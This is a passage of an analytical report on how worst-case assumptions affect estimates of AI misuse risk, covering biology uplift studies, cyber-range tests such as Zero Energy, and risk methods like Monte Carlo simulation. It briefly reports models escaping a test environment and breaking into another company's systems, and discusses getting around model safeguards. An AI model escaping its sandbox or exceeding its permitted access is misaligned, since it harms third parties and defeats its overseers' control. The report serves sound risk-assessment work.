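Wallace and colleagues were also cautious in how they compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models. They gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from the rivals and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Even so, they found that gpt-oss added only a little to the biological capabilities already available.

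They also warned against relying on such comparisons alone. Each new open-weight model may be only slightly more capable than the last, but a series of them could reach a dangerous level. A developer who looks only at marginal risk could approve every one.

### From a good score to real harm

No developer can safely test a whole biological attack. Most of the tests in the gpt-oss study were harmless substitutes for the steps that tend to hold attackers back. An assessor who infers a high risk of attack from a high score on one of these tests is assuming that all the other steps succeed.

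CSIS describes two studies that show how much this can matter. In one, non-experts who used an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success rose by a smaller factor. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 34% of the AI group would have.

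The other study was a randomised trial in a real laboratory, with 153 participants and AI models from mid-2025. AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multi-stage task. Someone looking at written tests would have expected a clear benefit. In 2025 the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, reported that leading models had exceeded expert baselines on various biology and chemistry tests.

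The trial does not rule out that AI helped. If half the participants had AI and 10% of the others completed the task, AI would have had to raise the completion rate to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If AI had only doubled the rate, the trial would probably have missed the effect. Models have also improved since mid-2025. Still, the trial does not support the assumption that someone who can write a good protocol with AI can also carry it out.

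In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make a similar criticism of hacking tests. Risk depends on how often harm happens and how bad it is. A capability score measures only part of what determines how often harm happens, because criminals may have no reason to use the capability. They are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection.

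Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. An industry group recorded a gradual rise in phishing until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. The work of writing emails had probably not been limiting how much phishing criminals did.

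Researchers may have measured the wrong skill by testing how convincing a model's emails are. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, these tests would overstate the model's value to those scammers.

These figures are weak evidence about AI in general. They count reports rather than losses, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. The argument is also weaker when a model can carry out most of an attack itself. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any criminal deciding to use them. In biology, a test score is much further from real harm because an attack still requires materials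 and a laboratory.

Even in hacking, a model's success rate depends on the target. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. An assessor who assumes that the attacker can find an easy target would use the 63% figure. The Elite result would be a better guide to an attack on one particular, very well-defended system.

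### Zero Energy: twelve break-ins out of twelve

The AI Security Institute also builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can break into them. These ranges are more realistic than hacking puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's work, criticised puzzles for their limited complexity and for representing defensive monitoring poorly. But the institute acknowledged in 2026 that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

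The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which draws on the institute's technical report, each model started without login details on a separate computer connected to the network. The testers told it only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

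GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. From GPT-6.2 Astra's results, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate under these conditions is above about 78%.

The conditions did not all favour the same side.

| Condition | In the test | Favoured |
|---|---|---|
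| The model's safeguards against hacking | Switched off | Attacker |
| Security staff or other active response | None | Attacker |
| Starting access | A router error let the model reach protected internal systems | Attacker |
| Windows protection for stored passwords | Switched off, because it worked badly in the simulation | Attacker |
| Software updates | From before September 2026 | Attacker |
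| Deliberately planted weakness | None | Defender |
| Network security | Hardened, with a design that government experts reviewed | Defender |
| Human help and internet access | None | Defender |
| Size of the network | Small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear |

Size could work either way, as Thesis9 explains. A small network has fewer ways in, but an attacker also has less to search through.

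This test did not assume a worst-case budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker in the second of RAND's five tiers, who has up to $10,000, could pay for about 60 runs at $168 each.

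The assumption about access was much more generous to the attacker. An ordinary criminal with $168 cannot buy GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. OpenAI released it with tighter protections for risky hacking requests and limited a more permissive version to approved security users, whom it still monitors. The attacker in the Zero Energy test therefore had little money but exceptional access to the model, as might a dishonest insider or someone who had stolen the model or found a reliable way around its safeguards.

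Assuming that a model's safeguards are switched off becomes more conservative as those safeguards improve. OpenAI's own tests give some idea of the effect. When OpenAI tried prompts designed to get around its models' refusals of hacking requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If a model without safeguards answers nearly everything, removing them would raise the share of such requests that Astra answers about 12-fold, from 8.5%, and the share that Sol answers about 2.4-fold, from 41%.

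These factors don't apply directly to the chance of a successful attack. An attacker can rephrase a request after a refusal, so the safeguards are weaker than one would expect from the percentages. But a long attack requires the model to cooperate many times, and repeated suspicious requests may lead the company to restrict the account.

The router error let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. In the ransomware model, raising the chance of getting into the network from 60% to 100% would make a complete attack two-thirds more likely. The effect could be larger for a hardened network, which should be harder to break into from outside. The institute plans to measure this in the next version of the range by testing separately from outside the network and from a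 foothold inside it.

Assuming that there are no defenders may be just as important, but there is little evidence on how much difference defenders make. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. Alias Robotics develops such systems, so it has an interest in the result. The range is also so wide that an assessor could use it to justify almost any allowance for defenders.

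The institute said its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The test suits that purpose well, because one of OpenAI's criteria is whether a model with only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target. But the test is a poor basis for estimating how often criminals will succeed against real companies, because the models did not have to avoid a security team, keep their access or cause any damage. The institute also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

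### When tests find too little

Defenders of worst-case testing usually reply to critics that testers often fail to bring out everything a model can do. The AI Security Institute called the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve it. It also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. A failed test may therefore be due more to the testers' methods than to the model's limits.

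Wallace and colleagues had similar doubts about their own study, although they had aimed to find the maximum. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools, although other researchers had improved results by dividing the work among several copies of a model. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material from the original training data, and an attacker might gain more by putting it back than by training the model on test questions.

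Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who think capability tests provide too little information about real risk, agree that the software around a model in a test is only one possible arrangement and that attackers may develop a better one.

Models can also improve after a test. *The Last Ones* is an older and easier range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But the newer version also solved a range that simulates an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had solved it.

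The change is much clearer over a longer period. In August 2025, neither o3 nor the retrained gpt-oss could solve any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, though most were easy. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network every time. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer. An assumption about attackers that looks extreme when a developer releases a model may look ordinary a year later. This matters most for open-weight models because the developer cannot withdraw them.

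This is a good reason to elicit more thoroughly, allow for future improvement and repeat tests, but it does not justify leaving out defenders or assuming that a novice has a laboratory. If testers think they have missed part of a model's ability, they can widen the range for that one input and explain why.

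## Does the arithmetic hold when the source of risk is an adversary?

Multiplying high values can exaggerate the risk from an attacker, just as it can exaggerate the risk from a chemical. The exaggeration is smaller if the inputs tend to be high together, as they often are with attackers. Attackers with money can also buy expertise, and they deliberately look for weak targets, whereas a household doesn't drink more well water because the water is contaminated. A combination of high values that would be rare among people living near a factory may therefore be common among attackers, who can plan for it.

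Some stacks of worst-case assumptions about AI misuse are therefore less extreme than the arithmetic from environmental risk assessment suggests. Others describe attackers who cannot exist, and a few understate the uplift from AI.

### Advantages that come together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of attackers are well resourced, 10% can draw on a model's full capabilities, and 20% take the easiest pathway. If these traits were independent, the share of attackers with all three would be 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 1 in 1,000.

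The three traits are unlikely to be independent, because money pays for experts who know how to prompt and retrain a model, and for time to compare pathways. If 80% of well-resourced attackers fully elicit the model's capabilities, and 80% of those also take the easiest pathway, the share of attackers with all three traits is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%. That is 32 times the 0.1% expected under independence, although the overall figures of 10% and 20% have not changed. The share can never exceed 5%, because only 5% of attackers are well resourced.

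Once an assessor has assumed a well-resourced attacker, adding the other two assumptions makes the attacker 50 times rarer if the traits are independent, but only about 1.6 times rarer if they are linked this closely. Without data on the real shares, the assessor cannot tell which figure is more accurate.

Dependence also matters within a single attack. Suppose an attack has eleven steps, and half of the attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step only 10% of the time. The average pass rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying that across eleven steps gives a success rate of about 1 in 2,000. But the skilled half complete 31% of their attacks, so the overall success rate is about 16%, more than 300 times higher.

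Murray and colleagues guard against this error in their ransomware model by asking for the chance of each step given that the attacker has passed the previous one. In the example, someone who has passed the first step is probably skilled and has an 82% chance of passing the second. Their simulation also takes all its inputs from one expert at a time, so if an expert gives high values for several inputs, those values stay together.

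Other inputs trade off against each other, so they can't all take their worst values at once. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. Waiting raises the success rate but reduces the number of attacks. If the chance varies evenly between 0 and 100% from day to day, someone who attacks every day succeeds about 183 times a year. Someone who waits for a chance of at least 90% attacks on about 37 days and succeeds on about 35, a success rate of 95%. An assessor who combined the higher number of attacks with the higher success rate would get 365 × 0.95, or 347 successes, nearly twice as many as any attacker could achieve.

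### The easiest pathway as ordinary behaviour

Attackers look for the easiest pathway, so assuming they take it may describe their behaviour rather than add caution. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans and cares only about succeeding. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. An assessor who treated the choice as a coin toss would put the chance of success at 45%, but an attacker who knows both figures will choose B, which makes it 60%.

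Research can improve the attacker's chances further. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, they will use B in the 60% of cases where it does and A in the rest. Their overall chance is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. An assessor who uses the average success rate of the pathway that looks easiest would underestimate this attacker's chances. Such research is realistic in hacking, where people can test an attack on a private copy of a program.

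What the attacker can find out also changes the best defence. In the example, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. Brown and Cox's figures imply these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out | Defend heavily against B | Defend partly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
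| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The bottom row follows Brown and Cox in assuming that the attacker uses A if both plans would work. The chance of a successful attack rises from 60% when the attacker can find out nothing more to 72% in this row, because every attack that happens succeeds. Brown and Cox consider this case the safest for the defender because the attacker gives up if neither plan would work, which does make an attack less likely.

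Which pathway is easiest can also be hard to see from overall success rates. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two types of attack:

| | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B succeeds about twice as often as type A for both groups, but an assessor who saw only the bottom row would think type A was four times as likely to succeed. Type A's overall rate is high only because elite attackers made most of the type A attempts. If the defender strengthened defences against type A and attackers switched to type B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

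In the example, elite attackers choose type A in 1,000 of their 1,011 attacks, even though type B succeeds more often. They may be choosing badly, or type A may do more damage.

Analysts often calculate terrorism risk by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage it would do. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), a reply to a critic, Brown and Cox drew the wider conclusion that correlations between these three factors can reverse the resulting ranking of threats.

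### Do attackers choose well?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this question in 2006, when it ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Its model divided an attack into 17 stages, and experts supplied a probability for each choice the terrorists might make. In 2008, an expert committee argued in the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* that analysts should work out terrorists' choices from their aims instead of asking experts to guess them. In the DHS model, terrorists would be no more likely to use an agent if scientists learned that it was far deadlier than they had thought.

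Five members of the committee developed the argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wrote that multiplying together small probabilities for each of the adversary's choices made the threat look too small. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they said, experts would have given low probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and planes as the weapon, so the calculated risk would have seemed insignificant.

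A typical scenario in the DHS model had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, which is not a mistake in itself, because the model added up a great many scenarios. But such probabilities are misleading if they take too little account of how much harm each of an attacker's options would do. DHS's 28 agents and eight types of target make 224 combinations. Suppose only one of them could cause mass deaths. Attackers choosing at random would pick it once in 224 attacks on average, whereas attackers who knew about it could use it every time. Ignoring how attackers choose can therefore compound underestimates of risk, just as stacking upper bounds compounds overestimates.

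DHS (2008) replied that the committee's approach amounted to "worst-case based planning". It argued that terrorists would not know which early decisions led to the most deaths, since even the US government could not always predict this after a decade of modelling. DHS said a model of terrorists' decisions should use the consequences they expect, but that the necessary data did not exist. It also said its experts had considered terrorists' aims when estimating probabilities.

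In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended using expert probabilities. They proposed estimating these probabilities for current defences and revising them when the defences change, but admitted that it is almost impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a change. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot allow for what terrorists know if the terrorists know more than the analysts do.

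The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. The National Research Council accepted that its method would "produce a conservative estimate of risk". Parnell and colleagues described terrorists as choosing the best option within the limits they perceive, which means they can make mistakes. On either view, assuming that attackers will take the easiest pathway is conservative only to the extent that they fail to find it.

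This limits the exaggeration. Suppose half of all attackers find the easiest pathway and are as capable as the rest. The average success rate is then at least half what it would be if everyone found it, so assuming everyone does can at most double the estimate. If only one attacker in ten finds it, the estimate could be up to ten times too high.

DHS's reply may weaken as AI improves. CSIS says AI can provide information, planning and troubleshooting, and attackers need all three to compare pathways. A model could therefore increase risk by helping someone choose an attack as well as carry it out. A test that tells participants which pathway to follow cannot measure the model's help with that choice.

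### The best of a hundred attackers

Another reason to consider an exceptional attacker is that a large group of attackers will probably include one. If there are 100 independent attackers, the chance that at least one is in the top 1% for ability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 attackers, it is 95%. The chance is lower if attackers resemble one another. If the 100 belong to ten gangs, each with ten equally able members, it falls to about 10%, because there are only ten independent draws.

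This argument justifies including an exceptional attacker in the estimate, but not assuming that every attacker is equally capable. If the top 1% of attackers succeed half the time and the rest succeed 1% of the time, 100 attackers who each try once will average about 1.5 successes. Assuming that all 100 are as capable as the top attacker raises the estimate to 50, about 34 times the correct figure.

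The error matters most when each success adds to the harm, as with ransomware, where fifty successful attacks do far more damage than one or two. With a pandemic virus, an assessor may care mainly about whether anyone releases it at all. In the example, the chance of at least one success is already 78%, so treating every attacker as exceptional exaggerates it only slightly, by making success almost certain.

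If success is rare, the exaggeration is also large for a single catastrophe. Suppose only the top 1% of attackers can succeed, and they do so one time in ten. The chance of at least one success among 100 attackers is about 10%. Assuming that all 100 have the top attacker's ability again raises the estimate to almost 100%.

Assessors also need to distinguish an exceptional attacker from an upper bound on the average attacker. In the ransomware model, the chance of success has a 95th percentile of 43%, which reflects uncertainty about a whole class of criminal groups. If the true rate is that high, it applies to the whole class, so multiplying it by the total number of attempts is consistent. It would be inconsistent to multiply the single best group's success rate by every group's attempts.

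### Strong attackers and uplift

Assuming a strong attacker raises the estimate of what someone could do with a model, but it can lower the estimate of uplift, because that attacker might have succeeded anyway. The chances of success in this table are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 10% | 9 percentage points |
| State programme | 80% | 85% | 5 percentage points |
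| Novice without AI, state programme with AI | 1% | 85% | 84 percentage points |

The bottom row does not describe any actor's uplift, but an assessor could still arrive at it by having an expert team test the model and comparing the result with what novices can do without it.

Strong attackers don't always gain less from AI than weak ones. In Murray and colleagues' nine models, AI doesn't consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. A capable actor may gain more because they already have everything else the attack requires. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. The work required expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice with the same models would have had no way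 to make the viruses they designed.

AI may increase the chance of success most for people with intermediate skill. In the study of virus-recovery protocols mentioned earlier, AI multiplied non-experts' odds of success by 4.7. If it did the same for everyone, someone with a 1% chance would rise to 4.5% and someone with a 95% chance would rise to 99%, a gain of about four percentage points each. Someone with a 50% chance would rise to 82%, a gain of 32 points. Evaluators who tested only novices and top experts would miss the group that benefited most.

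### How a cautious baseline hides uplift

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they switch off safety equipment for maintenance, which temporarily raises the risk. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) gives a hypothetical example of a plant with two independent safety systems. The best estimate is that each fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed, while a conservative estimate is 1 in 100.

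| | Conservative estimate | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both systems fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of failure with one system switched off | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Increase during maintenance | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Share of the year's risk from 12 hours of maintenance | 12% | 58% |

The conservative figures overstate the normal risk a hundredfold but the risk during maintenance only tenfold, so they understate how much riskier maintenance is than normal operation. A manager who relied on them would not know that most of the year's risk came from the 12 hours of maintenance.

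AI can likewise remove a barrier, such as an attacker's lack of knowledge. Suppose 5% of attackers could pass that barrier without AI, all attackers could pass it with AI, and 10% of those who pass it complete the rest of the attack. AI then raises the success rate from 0.5% to 10%, a 20-fold increase. A cautious assessor might assume that 50% could have passed the barrier without AI. The success rate would then only double, from 5% to 10%, and the uplift would fall from 9.5 percentage points to 5.

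The cautious assumption overstates the risk without AI and therefore understates uplift, the risk that AI adds. Someone who wanted a high estimate of uplift would have to set that baseline low. An assessor has to decide whether the estimate should describe total risk or uplift before choosing a cautious value.

### The ceiling on probabilities

Unlike a concentration, which can be a thousand times higher than expected, a probability cannot exceed 1. In the ransomware model, the most likely value for the probability of completing all eleven steps is 6.4%. Assuming that every step is certain to succeed would raise it less than 16-fold.

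Probabilities cannot exceed 1, but the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage have no such ceiling. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the ransomware model, the experts disagreed much more about these quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about the quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues suggest that the ceiling on probabilities may explain the difference. The largest exaggerations may therefore come from assumptions about how many people attack and how often, which capability tests do not measure.

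The ceiling of 1 on a probability does little to limit overstatement when the true probability is tiny. A 1 in a million chance of a successful attack can be overstated a million-fold. The possible overstatement shrinks as success becomes more likely. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network in every run, so assuming certain success under the same conditions would overstate the probability very little.

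To save the experts' time, Murray and colleagues did not ask how AI would affect steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success. Raising one such step from 85% to 100% makes the whole attack only about 18% more likely to succeed. But four steps at 85% have a 52% chance of all succeeding, so making all four certain would nearly double the attack's chance of success. Skipping steps that each look unimportant can therefore miss a sizeable uplift.

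Small changes in a probability close to 100% also matter when attackers can repeat an attack. The National Research Council considered a terrorist who has succeeded once and continues until caught. If the chance of getting away with each further attack is 90%, the expected total is ten attacks. At 95%, it is 20. The council doubted that the probability would stay constant, however, because defenders would react after the first attack.

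### What a pass-or-fail threshold hides

A capability threshold turns an assessment into a yes or no, so excess caution matters only if it changes the answer. Suppose a developer sets a limit on risk and uses an estimate that is ten times too high. The developer will wrongly flag only the models whose true risk is between a tenth of the limit and the limit itself. A developer who sees only the yes or no cannot tell whether the estimate was two or a hundred times too high.

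El-Shanawany points out that conservative estimates can show only that a risk is below some value. If a model fails a conservative assessment, the developer therefore doesn't know how much protection it needs. Safeguards that reduce misuse tenfold would be enough if the risk were five times the limit, but not if it were 500 times. Murray and colleagues make a related criticism of capability thresholds. They argue that developers who don't measure risk cannot know how much their safeguards reduce it or show that the safeguards are sufficient.

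DHS's bioterrorism results also did not show the size of the risk, because DHS divided them all by an undisclosed number so that the average risks from the 28 agents added up to 1. The National Research Council noted that these figures would have been the same if the expected deaths from every agent had been cut to a third.

When developers release a series of improving models, overestimating the risk makes them act early. If the risk doubles with each release, an estimate that is ten times too high will reach the developer's limit three or four releases before the true risk does. The early warning might be useful if safeguards take a long time to build. But a developer who doesn't know how much the estimate exaggerates the risk can't tell how early the warning is.

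### When ordinary attackers catch up

Cheap, capable models narrow the gap between rich and ordinary attackers. The AI Security Institute's median successful break-in with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a large budget for running a model no longer gives an attacker much advantage in this kind of attack.

In the earlier example, assuming that all 100 attackers were exceptional overstated the number of successes 34-fold. Suppose a new model raises the success rate of ordinary attackers from 1% to 25%, and that of exceptional attackers from 50% to 60%. The same assumption now overstates the number only 2.4-fold. The stacked estimate is more accurate only because the true average has risen from 1.5 successes to about 25.

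Other advantages of wealthy attackers will last longer. As CSIS notes, AI cannot supply enriched uranium, centrifuges or the materials needed to make a virus. Assessors should therefore consider each part of "well resourced" separately. Assuming an attacker can afford to run a model for days may exaggerate the risk very little, while assuming the same attacker has a virus laboratory may still exaggerate it a great deal.

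## What methods replace a stack of upper bounds?

There are several ways to make a cautious estimate without multiplying upper bounds. The simplest takes a few minutes with a calculator. The most demanding requires a probability distribution for each important input, and sometimes a second distribution to describe uncertainty about the first, but it lets the assessor state how cautious the result is, provided the distributions are believable.

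### Raising one input and averaging the rest

The simplest alternative, from EPA's *Guidelines for Exposure Assessment* (1992), is to set one or more of the most sensitive inputs at or near their maximum values and the rest at their means, to get an estimate above the 90th percentile.

Suppose residents drink from wells contaminated with a chemical, and an assessor wants to know how much of it they swallow while living there. The amount is the concentration in the water, times the litres drunk per year, times the years at the address. The figures below are invented. The three inputs are independent and lognormal, with geometric standard deviations of 3, 1.5 and 2.5 respectively.

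| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration (micrograms per litre) | 10 | 18 | 61 |
| Water drunk (litres per year) | 400 | 434 | 779 |
| Years at the address | 10 | 15 | 45 |

The next table compares the possible estimates.

| Method | Amount swallowed (milligrams) | Residents who swallow more |
|---|---|---|
| All three inputs at their means | 121 | 23% |
| Water at its 95th percentile, others at their means | 217 | 13% |
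| Concentration at its 95th percentile, others at their means | 403 | 6% |
| True 95th percentile of the amount | 462 | 5% |
| Concentration and years at their 95th percentiles, water at its mean | 1,194 | 1.1% |
| All three at their 95th percentiles | 2,143 | 0.4% |

The full stack is 4.6 times the true 95th percentile and 18 times the mean. Raising only the concentration comes close to the true 95th percentile. Raising only the water intake misses EPA's target, because people differ too little in how much they drink. The rule therefore works only if the assessor knows which input matters most. "Near the maximum" is also vague. Moving the concentration from its 95th to its 99th percentile more than doubles the estimate, to 851 milligrams.

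EPA's *Exposure Assessment and Risk Descriptors*, which predates the guidelines and was posted online in 2015, warns against combining values that make no sense together, such as low body weight with high intake of food or water. It also allows more than two maximum values if the assessor has split the main inputs into smaller parts. It lets assessors with almost no data start from a deliberately excessive estimate and "back off" until the result seems realistic, but acknowledges that this leaves large uncertainty.

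British nuclear engineers use a similar rule. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by UK nuclear operators, recommends setting about two inputs near their 95th percentiles and the rest at their means. How cautious this is depends on how much the inputs vary. The guide lists twelve elements in a calculation of the dose from an airborne release. If twelve independent lognormal inputs each have a geometric standard deviation of 1.5, the rule gives the 94th percentile of the result. With a geometric standard deviation of 3, it gives the 99.4th, because the mean of a widely varying input is well above its median.

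### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation replaces the choice of a value for each input with thousands of random choices. For the wells, it works like this:

1. The analyst gives each input a distribution, such as the lognormal ones above.
2. A computer draws one value from each, say 25 micrograms per litre, 350 litres a year and 4 years.
3. It multiplies them, which gives 35 milligrams for this imaginary resident, and records the result.
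4. It repeats the last two steps, perhaps 10,000 times.
5. It sorts the results. The 9,500th is an estimate of the 95th percentile, and the average of all 10,000 is an estimate of the mean.

With 10,000 draws, the estimated 95th percentile will usually be within about 7% of the true 462 milligrams. Estimates farther into the tail are less stable, since only about ten draws lie above the 99.9th percentile. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) advises analysts to run more draws than they think necessary and to check that separate batches agree. Analysts can also use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into slices and draws from every slice, so the extremes are properly represented.

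More draws cannot correct a poor distribution. Suppose the assessor tested ten wells and calculated a geometric standard deviation of 3 for the concentration. The 95% confidence interval for the true geometric standard deviation runs from about 2.1 to 7.4. If it is 4, the 95th percentile of the amount swallowed is 667 milligrams, not 462. A report that gives 462 milligrams without this interval overstates the precision of the estimate.

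Short-term data can also misrepresent long-term exposure. For example, 100 people could each be in a separate room, with half the rooms clean and the others at pollution levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 50. A one-day survey would find five people exposed to levels above 45. But if people move between rooms at random, everyone's long-run average is close to 12.75. EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments* lists the use of short-term studies to estimate long-term exposure among the limitations that kept the agency from preferring Monte Carlo simulation.

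A simulation can also mislead if it ignores correlations between its inputs. Analysts most commonly assume that the inputs are independent, according to EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019). Suppose residents who stay longest also tend to have the most polluted wells, with a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of length of stay and contaminant concentration. The true 95th percentile is then 765 milligrams, and a simulation that assumed independence would be about 40% too low. Analysts seldom have data on these correlations. When they suspect one, EPA tells them to try a range of values and report how much the answer changes.

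Some analysts fill the gaps with expert judgment. The 1997 principles allow this but warn that the resulting distributions may be considerably biased, and that readers may mistake them for measurements. *Principles of Good Practice for the Use of Monte Carlo Techniques* (Burmaster and Anderson, 1994) proposed 14 rules, partly to make analysts separate their assumptions from their data.

A simulation also gives the analyst more choices than a fixed default does, and outsiders find those choices harder to see. Anyone can look up a default of 2 litres of water a day and dispute it. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the shape, spread and cut-off of every distribution, and any one of these can change the result. For example, Dawoud and Purucker's low limits on how much soil people swallow largely determined how excessive EPA's soil estimates looked. To address this, EPA requires enough documentation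 for someone else to reproduce the analysis. It also wants analysts to calculate the traditional point estimate and show where it falls in the simulated distribution. If the two differ greatly, the analyst has usually changed the data or the method, and the report should explain the change.

### Keeping variability and uncertainty apart

If 5% of a simulation's draws exceed a safety limit, one resident in twenty may be over the limit, or there may be a one-in-twenty chance that every resident is. The analyst cannot tell which is true if the simulation mixes variability between people with uncertainty about the facts.

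A two-stage simulation, which EPA calls two-dimensional, keeps variability and uncertainty separate by putting one simulation inside another. Suppose people's habits and wells vary as before, but the assessor is unsure of the median concentration. The best estimate is 10 micrograms per litre, and the uncertainty around it has a geometric standard deviation of 2.

The computer draws a possible median, say 14, simulates 10,000 residents using that median, and records the amount that 90% of them stay below. It repeats this with a newly drawn median each time until it has 1,000 such amounts. These describe the uncertainty about the population's 90th percentile.

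In this example, the median of the 1,000 amounts is about 270 milligrams and the 950th is about 840. The assessor can therefore report 95% confidence that 90% of residents swallow less than 840 milligrams. An official can see both the level of confidence and the percentage of residents, and can ask to change either.

The separation also shows what further research could achieve. Ninety per cent of the 1,000 amounts lie between 86 and 840 milligrams, and testing more wells would narrow that range. If the main concern is a resident with a badly polluted well, the assessor needs to find that well, and a better estimate of the median will not identify it.

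The method's weakness is that it requires an extra distribution. An assessor who was unsure of the concentration must now specify how unsure, and may have no better evidence for that. Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, object that the problem of choosing a shape and its parameters recurs one level up. The "95% confidence" is then only as good as the assessor's judgment of how uncertain they are.

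### Tiers of analysis

Few decisions need all this. EPA recommends a tiered approach, in which assessors start with a cautious screening estimate and do more only if the answer could change the decision. In the well example, the useful amount of work depends on the level of concern:

| Level of concern | What the assessor finds | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 milligrams | Even the full stack, 2,143, is lower | Stop |
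| 1,000 milligrams | The full stack is higher, but the true 95th percentile is less than half the limit | Simulate |
| 20 milligrams | The median, 40, is already twice the limit | Act, or look for better data, without simulating |

Before running a simulation, the assessor does a sensitivity analysis to find which inputs matter. Here, the concentration accounts for about 55% of the variation in the logarithm of the amount, the years for 38% and the water for 7%. Fixing the water at its mean would lower the simulated 95th percentile only from 462 to 457 milligrams, so collecting better data on drinking habits would be a waste of money. EPA advises analysts to use distributions only for the inputs that matter and to explain why they fixed the others.

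Under the 1997 principles, a simulation may not be worth doing if cleanup is cheap. It is more useful when cleanup is expensive and the exposure is close to the limit, or when officials have to rank several sites.

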